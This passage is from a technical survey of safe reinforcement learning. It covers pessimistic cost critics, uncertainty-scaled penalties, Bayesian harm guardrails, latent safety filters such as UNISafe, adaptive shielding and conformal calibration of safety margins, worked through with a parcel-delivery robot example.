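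Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, varies the weight on the pessimistic term from one case to the next. It first calculates an uncertainty score:

u = gᵀ(G + dI)⁻¹g

The vector g shows how the estimate would change with each of the critic's parameters, G sums the same information over a batch of training cases, and dI is a small stabilising term. The score is high when an estimate depends on parameters that the other cases hardly constrain. The weight is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, the method also moves the estimates for the most uncertain cases towards those of similar cases with low uncertainty.

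The error in the slope fell to 0.10. The new critic had a lower average cost than the conservative one on five of six simulated tasks and a higher reward on four. In the hardest button-pressing task, reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 while cost fell from 6.49 to 6.32, still above the limit of 5. Many of the differences in cost are small compared with the variation between runs. The new critic stayed within its cost limit on only two of the six tasks, and the conservative critic on one. Overestimating harm during training therefore did not reliably keep the finished agent within its limit.

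Borrowing estimates from similar cases helped, since measured harm rose on all six tasks when Bethell and colleagues removed that step. However, the step assumes that similar cases are similarly harmful, as the simulated watering robot assumed about cacti.

### Adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty

An agent with a model of its surroundings can inflate each predicted cost directly. A common way to measure the model's uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose five models predict shocks of 6.0, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1 and 9.0 g for the same kerb. Their mean is 7.0 g and their standard deviation is 1.19 g. With the limit still at 10 g, the decision depends on the rule:

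| Rule | Estimate used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 g | Go |
| Maximum | 9.0 g | Go |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 9.4 g | Go |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 10.6 g | Refuse |

The answer changes at a multiplier of 2.53, and nothing in the five predictions shows whether 2 or 3 is right. (With five models, the maximum is never more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so any larger multiplier is at least as strict as taking the maximum.)

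Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a penalty guarantees safety. The agent plans with its learned model under the constraint:

expected discounted sum of (c + κu) ≤ α

Here c is the predicted cost of a step, u is the model's uncertainty and κ is the multiplier. If u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and κ is large enough to convert that error into cost, then every plan that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the real one. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues give a u that meets the condition with probability 1 − δ:

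u = √(S/(8n) × ln(4SK/δ))

S is the number of states, K the number of actions, and n the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. Reducing u takes a lot of data. On a grid of 64 squares with four moves and a δ of 5%, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 7,900 trials of every move on every square, or about two million in all.

Ma and colleagues note that this penalty can be so large that no plan is permitted. In practice they use a simpler measure of uncertainty and adjust κ after every episode, where J is the cost that the agent actually incurred and η is a step size:

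κ ← κ + η(J − α)

On 100 random grids of 64 squares, the adaptive penalty caused no violations during training and came close to the best possible reward. Four fixed values of κ all did worse, because a value that was too low for one grid was too high for another. With the adaptive penalty, a simulated running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. On a harder driving task, where any skid counted as a violation, there were violations in 93 of 200 training episodes.

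The parcel robot cannot measure J after release, and κ shrinks if its software records J as zero. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, κ falls from 3 to below 2.53 after 94 deliveries, and the robot then accepts the kerb that it refused on its first day. The operator can only freeze κ. The penalty still varies because u rises wherever the models disagree, which is an advantage over a fixed margin. But the grid experiment shows how badly a single value of κ can suit a new environment.

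Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid tuning by deriving the multiplier from theory:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d)β/σ

C is an upper bound on the damage one step can do, d is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the model's confidence intervals, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The derivation assumes normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics with known constants, and well-calibrated confidence intervals. If C is 1, γ is 0.99, d is 4, β is 2 and σ is 1, the multiplier is 594. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add almost 6 units to the estimated damage of a step that can do at most 1 unit.

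Their agent also needs a fallback, here an existing policy that is slow but safe. Before each action, the agent adds the harm caused so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes that action and then switches to the fallback. If the sum reaches the harm budget, it switches immediately. Without harm reports, the recorded harm so far stays at zero and the agent switches too late. An operator could instead enter the pessimistic prediction for each past step, which would keep the total from being too low as long as the predictions weren't too low.

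### Learning costs from records without violations

These methods need examples of harm, which careful operators may not have. If a person always stops the robot just before a collision, the records contain no collisions, but they do include states from which the robot could not have avoided one on its own. An agent that treats every recorded state as safe will learn to enter those states too.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with written knowledge:

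1. A language model receives a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
2. The researchers check the function against up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should flag. They also check that it flags an acceptable share of the safe records. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.
3. Several models of the robot's movement, learned from the records, simulate short continuations from recorded states. The method keeps the continuations that end in a violation.
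4. A critic learns from these which states lead unavoidably to harm. At each simulated step it uses the worst outcome that any of the models predicts.

The stricter cost function shortens the simulations. If states near a collision already count as harmful, the models need to predict only a few steps ahead, so their errors have less time to grow.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated tasks after removing all violations from the training records. They counted an agent as safe if its scaled cost was at most 1. An existing method, FISOR, was safe on none of the tasks and had an average cost of 10.7. With the generated costs, it was safe on 15 tasks and its average cost was 0.6, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Safety got worse when the researchers did not ask for a stricter function or skipped the checks. Results also depended on the language model. The method as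 tested still needs a little evidence of harm, because it used the 100 unsafe examples.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the multiplier with a rule for deciding which theories are still credible given the data. Each theory gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. The guardrail uses the data to update each theory's prior probability to a posterior, then ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction q of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

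If the true theory has prior probability p and q is below δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest remaining estimate is never below the true chance of harm. To prove this, note that when the data come from the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × p. As long as the posterior stays above q, the true theory remains on the list and its estimate counts toward the maximum. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

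Suppose the parcel robot treats its five models as equally likely theories, each with normal noise of 1 g. The model that predicts 9.0 g gives a 15.9% chance of exceeding the limit, the next highest gives 0.2%, and the average across all five is 3.2%. With a threshold of 5%, a rule based on the average would let the robot proceed, but the guardrail would stop it. If later data cut the most pessimistic model's probability to 1%, a q of 0.05 would remove that model from the list and the robot could proceed. With a q of 0.005, the model would stay on the list and the guardrail would still stop the robot.

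Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depended on a hidden list of which features counted. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With a very small q, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and both deaths and rewards were low. With q close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a rejection threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to 93%.

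The guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theory required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. With a large q, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An operator who checks only how often a guardrail overestimates harm could therefore approve one that underestimates it for the most dangerous actions.

The guardrail also fails after release if missing reports count as harmless outcomes. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. Both fit the data equally well while the recording works. Once it stops, the second theory fits the data better, and it would predict no harm for the parcel robot.

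### Outcomes that can never be observed

If an agent can never observe an outcome, no amount of data will rule out the worst theory about it. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing among three directions. Right leads to a snake, up leads to gold, and left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which. Two worlds that differ only in what lies to the left look identical to the agent, so it has to follow the same policy in both. The minimax-optimal policy, meaning the one with the best worst case, is to take the gold and give up the treasure if there is one.

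One learning algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward to anything whose outcome it has not yet seen. To avoid giving up too soon, it reserves some episodes for trying to observe new outcomes. In a grid where some squares carried a hidden penalty of −10, the algorithm learned to avoid those squares, while an earlier algorithm kept entering them because it never corrected its random initial guesses. The test favoured pessimism because the hidden penalty was the lowest possible reward.

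This argument suggests that, at a customer's door, the parcel robot should attempt only the kinds of manoeuvre that the sensors covered in testing. The published algorithm would first need to change, because after a single observation it replaces the worst-case value with an optimistic estimate. This encourages learning but would be dangerous in a robot that gets no more reports. The engineers would also have to decide what counts as the same manoeuvre, since a cobbled kerb in the rain may differ from anything on the test course.

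### When pessimism goes too far or not far enough

Pessimism can build up until the agent does nothing. Suppose a route has 20 kerbs and the limit on total damage is 10 units. Each of five models predicts 0.9 units of damage at four of the kerbs and 0.3 at the others, and no two models predict 0.9 at the same kerb. Every model then predicts a total of 8.4 units, which is within the limit. An agent that takes the highest prediction at each kerb gets a total of 18 and refuses the route. Its total assumes that different models are right at different kerbs, which cannot be true if one model is right throughout. Adding up each model's predictions before taking the maximum avoids this, but requires running every model over the whole route. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to limit excessive caution, since some simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

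The opposite failure is harder to notice. The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior never settles, and repeatedly comes close to certainty in each theory, although both are wrong.

Models that share a mistake can also agree. Suppose five models, all trained before the robot's suspension wore out, predict 9.3, 9.4, 9.4, 9.4 and 9.5 g for a kerb. Their mean plus three standard deviations is 9.6 g, so the robot goes. The worn suspension adds 1 g of shock, and the parcel receives about 10.4 g. Only a margin of more than 8.5 standard deviations would have stopped the robot. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate from several critics after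 deployment, and describes this as a heuristic that raises costs where the critics disagree. It offers little protection where they agree but are wrong.

Successful training can produce such mistakes. As an agent becomes safer, its recent experience contains fewer failures, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a critic trained on that experience can stop recognising earlier kinds of failure. The paper's remedy is to store unsafe experience separately and keep training on it. This preserves what the critic learned about known failures but teaches it nothing about new ones, such as worn suspension. Adding a fixed 1 g to every estimate would have stopped the robot at that kerb whether or not the models agreed, so an operator has reason to keep some fixed margin alongside a penalty for uncertainty.

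## Widening the margin where the model is unsure

A fixed margin is too wide in familiar places and too narrow in new ones. Suppose the parcel robot makes 90% of its manoeuvres on smooth paving, where its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 g, and 10% on cobblestones, where the standard deviation is 2 g. To hold violations to 5% on each surface, it needs a margin of 1.64 g on paving and 3.29 g on cobblestones, or 1.81 g on average. A uniform margin of 1.81 g causes the same average delay and the same 5% of violations overall, but the violation rate is 3.5% on paving and 18% on cobblestones. The total excess shock is also about 40% higher, because the errors on cobblestones are larger.

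The simplest varying margin is a multiple of the predicted uncertainty, like the penalty that Ma and colleagues add to predicted costs. *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (2025) uses such a margin to keep a target within a surgical robot's field of view. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adjusts error bounds to a robot's speed, action and camera view, and finds that they give safer and more efficient plans than a single global bound.

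These margins require a good estimate of the error in each situation. For a surface missing from the test course, the engineers have no errors to measure, so they need another sign that the predictions are unreliable.

### What disagreement between models measures

One such sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models like the five that predicted shocks in the previous section. The models should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but they may disagree where there are none. Their disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove, such as the way loose gravel shifts under a wheel.

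If each model predicts a mean and a variance, the variance of their pooled prediction has one part for each kind:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of their means

Suppose five models predict the shock on two surfaces:

| | Gravel | New type of kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 g | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 g |
| Average of the models' variances | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of their means | 0 | 2 |
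| Total variance | 3 | 3 |

Total variance is the same on both surfaces, but the robot should respond to them differently. On gravel, the models give similar estimates of how much the shock varies, so a margin of 1.64 × √3, or about 2.8 g, should keep violations to 5%. At the new kerb, the same calculation would rely on predictions that may be wrong. A threshold on total variance that stopped the robot at the kerb would also stop it on gravel.

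The split between noise and model disagreement works only if the models are flexible enough. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that if all the models are straight lines and the true relationship is strongly curved, the ensemble counts its own misfit as noise. The lines may also agree closely, which would make disagreement low where the error is high.

The uncertainty can also be about the safety rule itself. The method in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) keeps every candidate rule that fits the yes-or-no labels collected so far. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of these rules, and looks for states where the rules differ so that a person can label them between runs. It never takes an unsafe action if the true rule is among the candidates and the agent starts with one policy known to be safe.

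Yes-or-no labels can leave a wide range of possible safe limits. If test parcels survived a kerb at 1 m/s and broke at 1.6 m/s, any speed limit between the two fits the data. Measuring the shocks would usually narrow that range. Nobody supplies labels after release, so the range stays as wide as it was at the end of testing.

### From an uncertainty threshold to a fallback

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats high uncertainty as a type of failure. Its method, UNISafe, extends a camera-based filter from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). A learned world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes after each action. A classifier gives z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if z represents a known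 failure. The filter can test actions in the world model before the robot takes them.

A world model can make absurd predictions that look ordinary. In one example from Seo and colleagues, the training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. Checking only the predicted states would have found nothing unusual, so UNISafe measures uncertainty for each combination of state and action.

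It uses a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. The uncertainty u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between the predictions:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Seo and colleagues use H = −log ∫ p² because it has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions. Subtracting the second term removes the spread that the networks model as noise. In the example above, u is 0 on gravel and 0.59 at the new kerb. If each model's variance at the kerb were 4 instead of 1, u would fall to 0.21, because the same differences between means would be smaller relative to the variation in shocks.

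The threshold ε comes from held-out runs of the same kind as the training data. In the simulations, Seo and colleagues ranked the scores of these runs and chose ε so that, in at least 95% of new runs of that kind, at least 95% of steps should fall below it. The new safety score is:

ℓ′ = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here κ is a positive scale factor. The score is negative if the state is a known failure or if u is above ε. The engineers no longer have to choose how much harm a unit of uncertainty is worth, but the choice of ε becomes just as important.

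A filter that reacted only once u had passed ε would often be too late. Reachability analysis finds the states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, using:

V = min{ℓ′, highest V that any action can lead to}

V is the worst score along the best path still available. Suppose the parcel robot cannot stop on a certain ramp. The ramp scores 2, but it ends on an unfamiliar surface that scores −1. V is then −1 everywhere on the ramp, so the filter keeps the robot off it. Seo and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model.

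During operation, the filter allows a proposed action if V for the predicted next state is above a small positive value. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy trained to keep V high. An extended version halts the robot and calls for help if u is also above ε for the fallback action. In a demonstration, this version kept working when the researchers changed the colour of a block and halted when they changed the scene more drastically.

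### A car with no examples of failure

The first test used a simulated car that had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area. The training data were 1,000 runs that never entered the strips. Seo and colleagues could calculate whether each state was safe, so they could count both false alarms and missed dangers. At the calibrated threshold, UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones.

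Loosening the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43% and raised the share of safe states classified correctly to 98%. Tightening it by 0.3 reduced the share for safe states to 85%. As with the parcel robot's margin, an operator who is unsure should lean towards caution, even though the looser threshold would look better in the operator's own figures.

Seo and colleagues also tried an ensemble that predicts only means, and measured the spread between them. They call this spread "total uncertainty", although it corresponds to only one of the two terms in the formula above. It ignores the size of the noise, so a 1 g disagreement counts the same on gravel as on smooth paving. On the car task, which had little noise, it did nearly as well, correctly classifying 88% of safe states and 97% of unsafe ones.

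In another version of the task, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data included 50 random runs, some of which ended in failure. From 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the filter that ignored uncertainty. Over all safe starts, UNISafe's rate was 97% and the other filter's was 98%, so the benefit appeared only in the hard cases. The benefit also depended on the data containing few failures. With 500 or more random runs, both filters classified states equally well.

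Unfamiliar states are not always dangerous. Driving out of the mapped area, for example, was a safe way for the car to avoid the obstacle, but the data did not include it. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off UNISafe's uncertainty penalty outside that area. This fix is not available to a robot on a customer's street, which has no list of harmless unfamiliar places.

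### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative offline method (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
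| Conservative offline method with a world model (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| World model, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with spread of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The two conservative methods use a pessimistic loss, much like the safety critic's in the previous section, and do not measure uncertainty. COMBO changed more than half of all actions but did not reduce the total number of failures, so an operator cannot judge a filter by how often it intervenes.

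The spread of means gave slightly fewer failures than the divergence, a difference that chance could explain, but left 20 more tasks per hundred unfinished. If we take these figures at face value, the spread of means is the better choice only when a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task, which may well be true for a fragile parcel.

Accounting for uncertainty mattered more when the arm used a policy that imitated 200 safe runs. Without a filter, this policy failed in 44% of attempts. The filter that ignored uncertainty raised the failure rate to 51%, while UNISafe lowered it to 15%, with 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with 0.5u subtracted from its reward as a penalty, but it still failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. One likely reason is that a high enough reward can outweigh a penalty but cannot override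 a threshold.

In the hardware trial, a robot arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without toppling it. The researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty, even though the researchers had given that filter a stricter cutoff to help it. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt a bad sequence, but the trial does not measure how often it would interrupt sequences that would have succeeded, because every recorded sequence was known to fail.

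### What the threshold guarantees

The formal guarantee limits how often the filter raises false alarms by flagging steps in familiar runs. It doesn't limit how many dangerous steps the filter misses. If u came from a random number generator, the calibrated threshold would still flag few familiar steps, but it would flag dangerous steps no more often than familiar ones. Evidence that UNISafe catches danger therefore has to come from the experiments.

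The guarantee also does not cover noise. On the gravel in the example, u is 0, and the filter uses the average outcome even though the shock varies widely. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds disturbances to the predicted outcomes, so that the filter also accounts for plausible outcomes that are worse than average.

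Calibrating on labelled hazards gives the opposite guarantee, a limit on missed hazards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this on a simulated ball in a maze, with a target miss rate of 2%. A filter based on an ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards as safe, but 15% of those caused by a movable block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model had left it out of the latent state. On 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one.

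A separate image encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished 86% of the pairs. The filter built on it accepted 3% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. An ensemble would not have solved the original problem, because networks that receive the same latent state cannot disagree about a block that is missing from it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* likewise found that control based on latent states can be unsafe when those states omit the feature that determines safety.

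### Models that agree on the wrong answer

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car with a slippery patch that raised its speed by half and did not appear in the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed when the car entered the patch and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks made the same mistake as one another, as the parcel robot's five models did after its suspension wore out.

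Ensemble disagreement can also mislead when the world has not changed. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that long predictions in a widely used type of world model drift towards familiar states, so disagreement shrinks while prediction error grows. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well when actions came from the usual policy, with a correlation of 0.678. With random actions the correlation was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no warning when the agent most needed it.

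Uncertainty scores with the wrong scale are easier to repair than scores that rank cases wrongly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble of independently trained models on predictions 100 steps ahead. Ranges that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained 15%. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives one reason why the scale is arbitrary. When networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement elsewhere comes from their random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance of the disagreement. If every score is too low by the same factor, UNISafe's threshold falls by that factor too and its decisions stay the same, but no threshold can separate dangerous cases from familiar ones if the dangerous cases score no higher.

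UNISafe, which was too confident on a slippery road, was too cautious when a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they tested, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

### Widening the margin after a wrong prediction

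An agent can often check its predictions without knowing whether it caused harm. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction, and acts on the lowest V in that region. Repeated large errors widen the region, up to a preset limit. On the slippery patch, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time. In a hardware test with delayed images, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. However, it needs some warning, because the region grows only after an error occurs.

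The comparison used to adjust the margin has to be with something outside the model. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's cutoff using the difference between the learned V and the target used to train it, and this method beat fixed cutoffs in the paper's own tests. When Cao and Bansal tried it on the slippery patch, the difference stayed at zero for several steps because V and its target came from the same mistaken model.

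Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, go further and update the model as well as the margin. They study robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties change between runs without the robot being told. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and refits the weights to the robot's latest movements. When the robot comes near a hazard, a shield samples several actions from the policy and scores each one:

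score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ

Γ is an upper bound on the prediction error, and it rises after recent mistakes. L is the most that clearance can change per unit of error. The factor of 2 covers errors about both the robot and its surroundings. Suppose an action has a predicted clearance of 0.30 m and L is 1. If Γ is 0.05 m, the score is 0.20 m and the shield allows the action. If the robot starts to slide and Γ rises to 0.18 m, the score is −0.06 m and the shield blocks it.

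If no sampled action has a positive score, the shield takes the one with the highest score, which may still be harmful. The theorem therefore limits the average violation rate to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that an error exceeds Γ and ε̄ accounts for steps without a safe choice. With a δ of 2% and no safe choice in 5% of steps, the limit is 6.9%, so a dependable fallback could matter more than a better error bound.

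Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with physical properties between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values, then tested them outside that range with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true physical values. Running time rose by 5% to 45%. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the data used to build the model cover extreme conditions poorly.

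Both methods suit an agent that receives no harm reports, as long as the change that causes harm also causes prediction errors the agent can observe. If worn suspension makes the parcel robot tilt more than predicted, its margin will widen. If only the shock inside the parcel changes, the margin may even narrow.

### Changing the limit during operation

Sometimes the operator learns of a new danger and wants to change the limit without retraining the robot. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that accepts an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter measures how similar the robot's predicted states are to the image, and blocks actions that would make them too similar. During training, the filter treats random images from the world model's data as forbidden outcomes, so it learns to avoid whichever outcome the operator later chooses.

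A threshold on similarity sets the margin. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it on pairs of images that a user would count as close. When they defined "close" for a simulated car as within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m, the car's nearest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. They used the same trained filter for all three limits. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 94%, slightly below the 97% of a filter trained on a single fixed limit.

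The similarity measure had to be trained separately. The filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used the world model's raw latent states, and 8% after Agrawal and colleagues trained the measure on known positions. When a real robot arm swept objects across a table, the filter with the trained measure kept them outside the forbidden region more than 98% of the time.

The method assumes that the forbidden outcome resembles the images the world model was trained on. It also widens the margin only around dangers someone has noticed, and an operator who never hears about broken parcels has no new picture to supply.

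## Calibrating the margin on labelled trials

If the prediction errors are normal, a 1% risk requires a margin of 2.33 g, and if the engineers assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality raises this to 9.95 g. With calibration, they don't have to choose between these two margins. They run the finished robot on test parcels with sensors, rank the errors in its predictions, and read the margin off the ranking. They need no model of the errors, and the guarantee holds for the number of trials they have, not only as that number goes to infinity. It also holds if the shock predictor is poor, although the margin will then be wide.

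These trials form a calibration set, which the engineers keep out of training because a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it was trained on. The standard procedure is split conformal prediction, part of a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s.

### Ranking the errors

Suppose the robot has made n calibration manoeuvres and is about to make one more, whose error nobody will measure. The method assumes that the n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones.

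Now imagine all n + 1 errors in order of size. Since every order is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of being in each of the n + 1 places, and its chance of being in one of the first k is k/(n + 1). It is in one of those places exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error. If the engineers use that error as the margin, the chance of a violation is therefore 1 − k/(n + 1). To keep this at or below α, they choose:

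k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

(Ties between errors can only make a violation less likely.)

With 99 trials and a 5% target, k is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. At 1%, k is 99 and the margin is the largest error. For the parcel robot's normal errors, these margins average about 1.68 g and 2.50 g. Engineers who knew the distribution would use 1.64 g and 2.33 g. Not knowing the distribution's shape enlarges the margin much less here than it does with Chebyshev's inequality.

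With 98 trials and a 1% target, the formula requires the 99th smallest error, which does not exist. No finite margin then meets the target, so the robot cannot move. In general, a target of α requires at least 1/α − 1 trials. A 20-manoeuvre delivery requires a target of 0.05% per manoeuvre, and therefore at least 1,999 trials.

Engineers can avoid dividing the risk by recording the largest error in each test delivery and using the largest of 99 such values as the margin. This limits the risk per delivery to 1%, however the errors within a delivery depend on one another. If all 20 errors in a delivery are identical, the margin is no wider than for a single manoeuvre. The amount of testing is about the same, since 99 deliveries contain 1,980 manoeuvres.

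### What the percentage is an average of

The 5% is an average over both the draw of the calibration trials and the draw of the new delivery. A company usually calibrates once and keeps that margin. If its 99 trials happened to be easy, the margin is too narrow for every later delivery.

If errors are independent and have a continuous distribution, the violation rate from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With 99 trials and a 5% target, the violation rate averages 5% across calibration sets, but it is above 5% for 44% of them and at least 9% for one in twenty. With the same number of trials and a 1% target, it is at least 3% for one in twenty.

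Dong, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, point to a stricter guarantee for one fixed calibration set. Their simulated robot enlarges each obstacle it detects by a calibrated factor, and engineers can calibrate to a lower target rate than they need, so that the true rate meets the real target with a chosen level of confidence. For the parcel robot, 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% means using the second-largest of 99 errors instead of the fifth-largest, which widens the average margin from 1.68 to 2.14 g. For a rate of at most 1%, the same confidence in the margin the robot will actually use takes 299 trials, which is why the earlier calculation for a fixed error bound required 300 test manoeuvres. Calibrating on 99 trials secures that rate only on average across calibration sets.

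The guarantee also averages over situations, so a uniform margin with 5% violations overall can still fail on 18% of manoeuvres on cobblestones. A customer in a cobbled street then faces more than three times the advertised risk, even though the guarantee still holds. The engineers can calibrate each surface separately, but each surface then needs its own trials. A 1% target requires 99 trials on cobblestones, which means about 990 trials in all if they sample ordinary routes, where one manoeuvre in ten is on cobblestones. They could never gather enough trials to give each customer a separate guarantee.

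### From counting violations to measuring harm

A yes-or-no count treats a shock of 10.1 g like one of 15 g. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to graded losses. Let Lᵢ(m) be the loss on trial i with margin m, and let B be the largest loss possible. The engineers choose the smallest m for which:

(L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the loss on the delivery that has not happened yet. To see why it is enough, suppose the engineers already knew that loss. They would choose the smallest margin at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This margin depends only on which cases are in the pool, not on their order, and by exchangeability the new delivery is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss is therefore the pool's average, which is at most α. The engineers don't know the new loss, so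 they use B, its largest possible value. This can only widen the margin, and a wider margin doesn't increase the loss.

With 100 trials, a yes-or-no loss and a 5% target, the engineers can accept a margin that would have allowed at most four violations, because (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. Five violations would be exactly 5% of the trials, but (5 + 1)/101 is 5.94%, which exceeds the target. With 99 trials, the limit is also four. Four of the 99 errors are larger than the 95th smallest, so the two methods agree.

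For graded harm, suppose the loss is the excess shock in g, capped at 5 g because a parcel hit that hard is broken anyway, and the target is an average excess of 0.02 g. The correction is 5/(n + 1), which must not exceed 0.02, so the engineers need at least 249 trials before any margin qualifies. With 499 trials, they can accept a total excess of 5 g, and the margin comes out near 1.9 g. If they knew the distribution, a margin of about 1.7 g would be enough. Rare but severe harm takes many trials to certify because the formula includes the worst possible loss even if no one has observed it.

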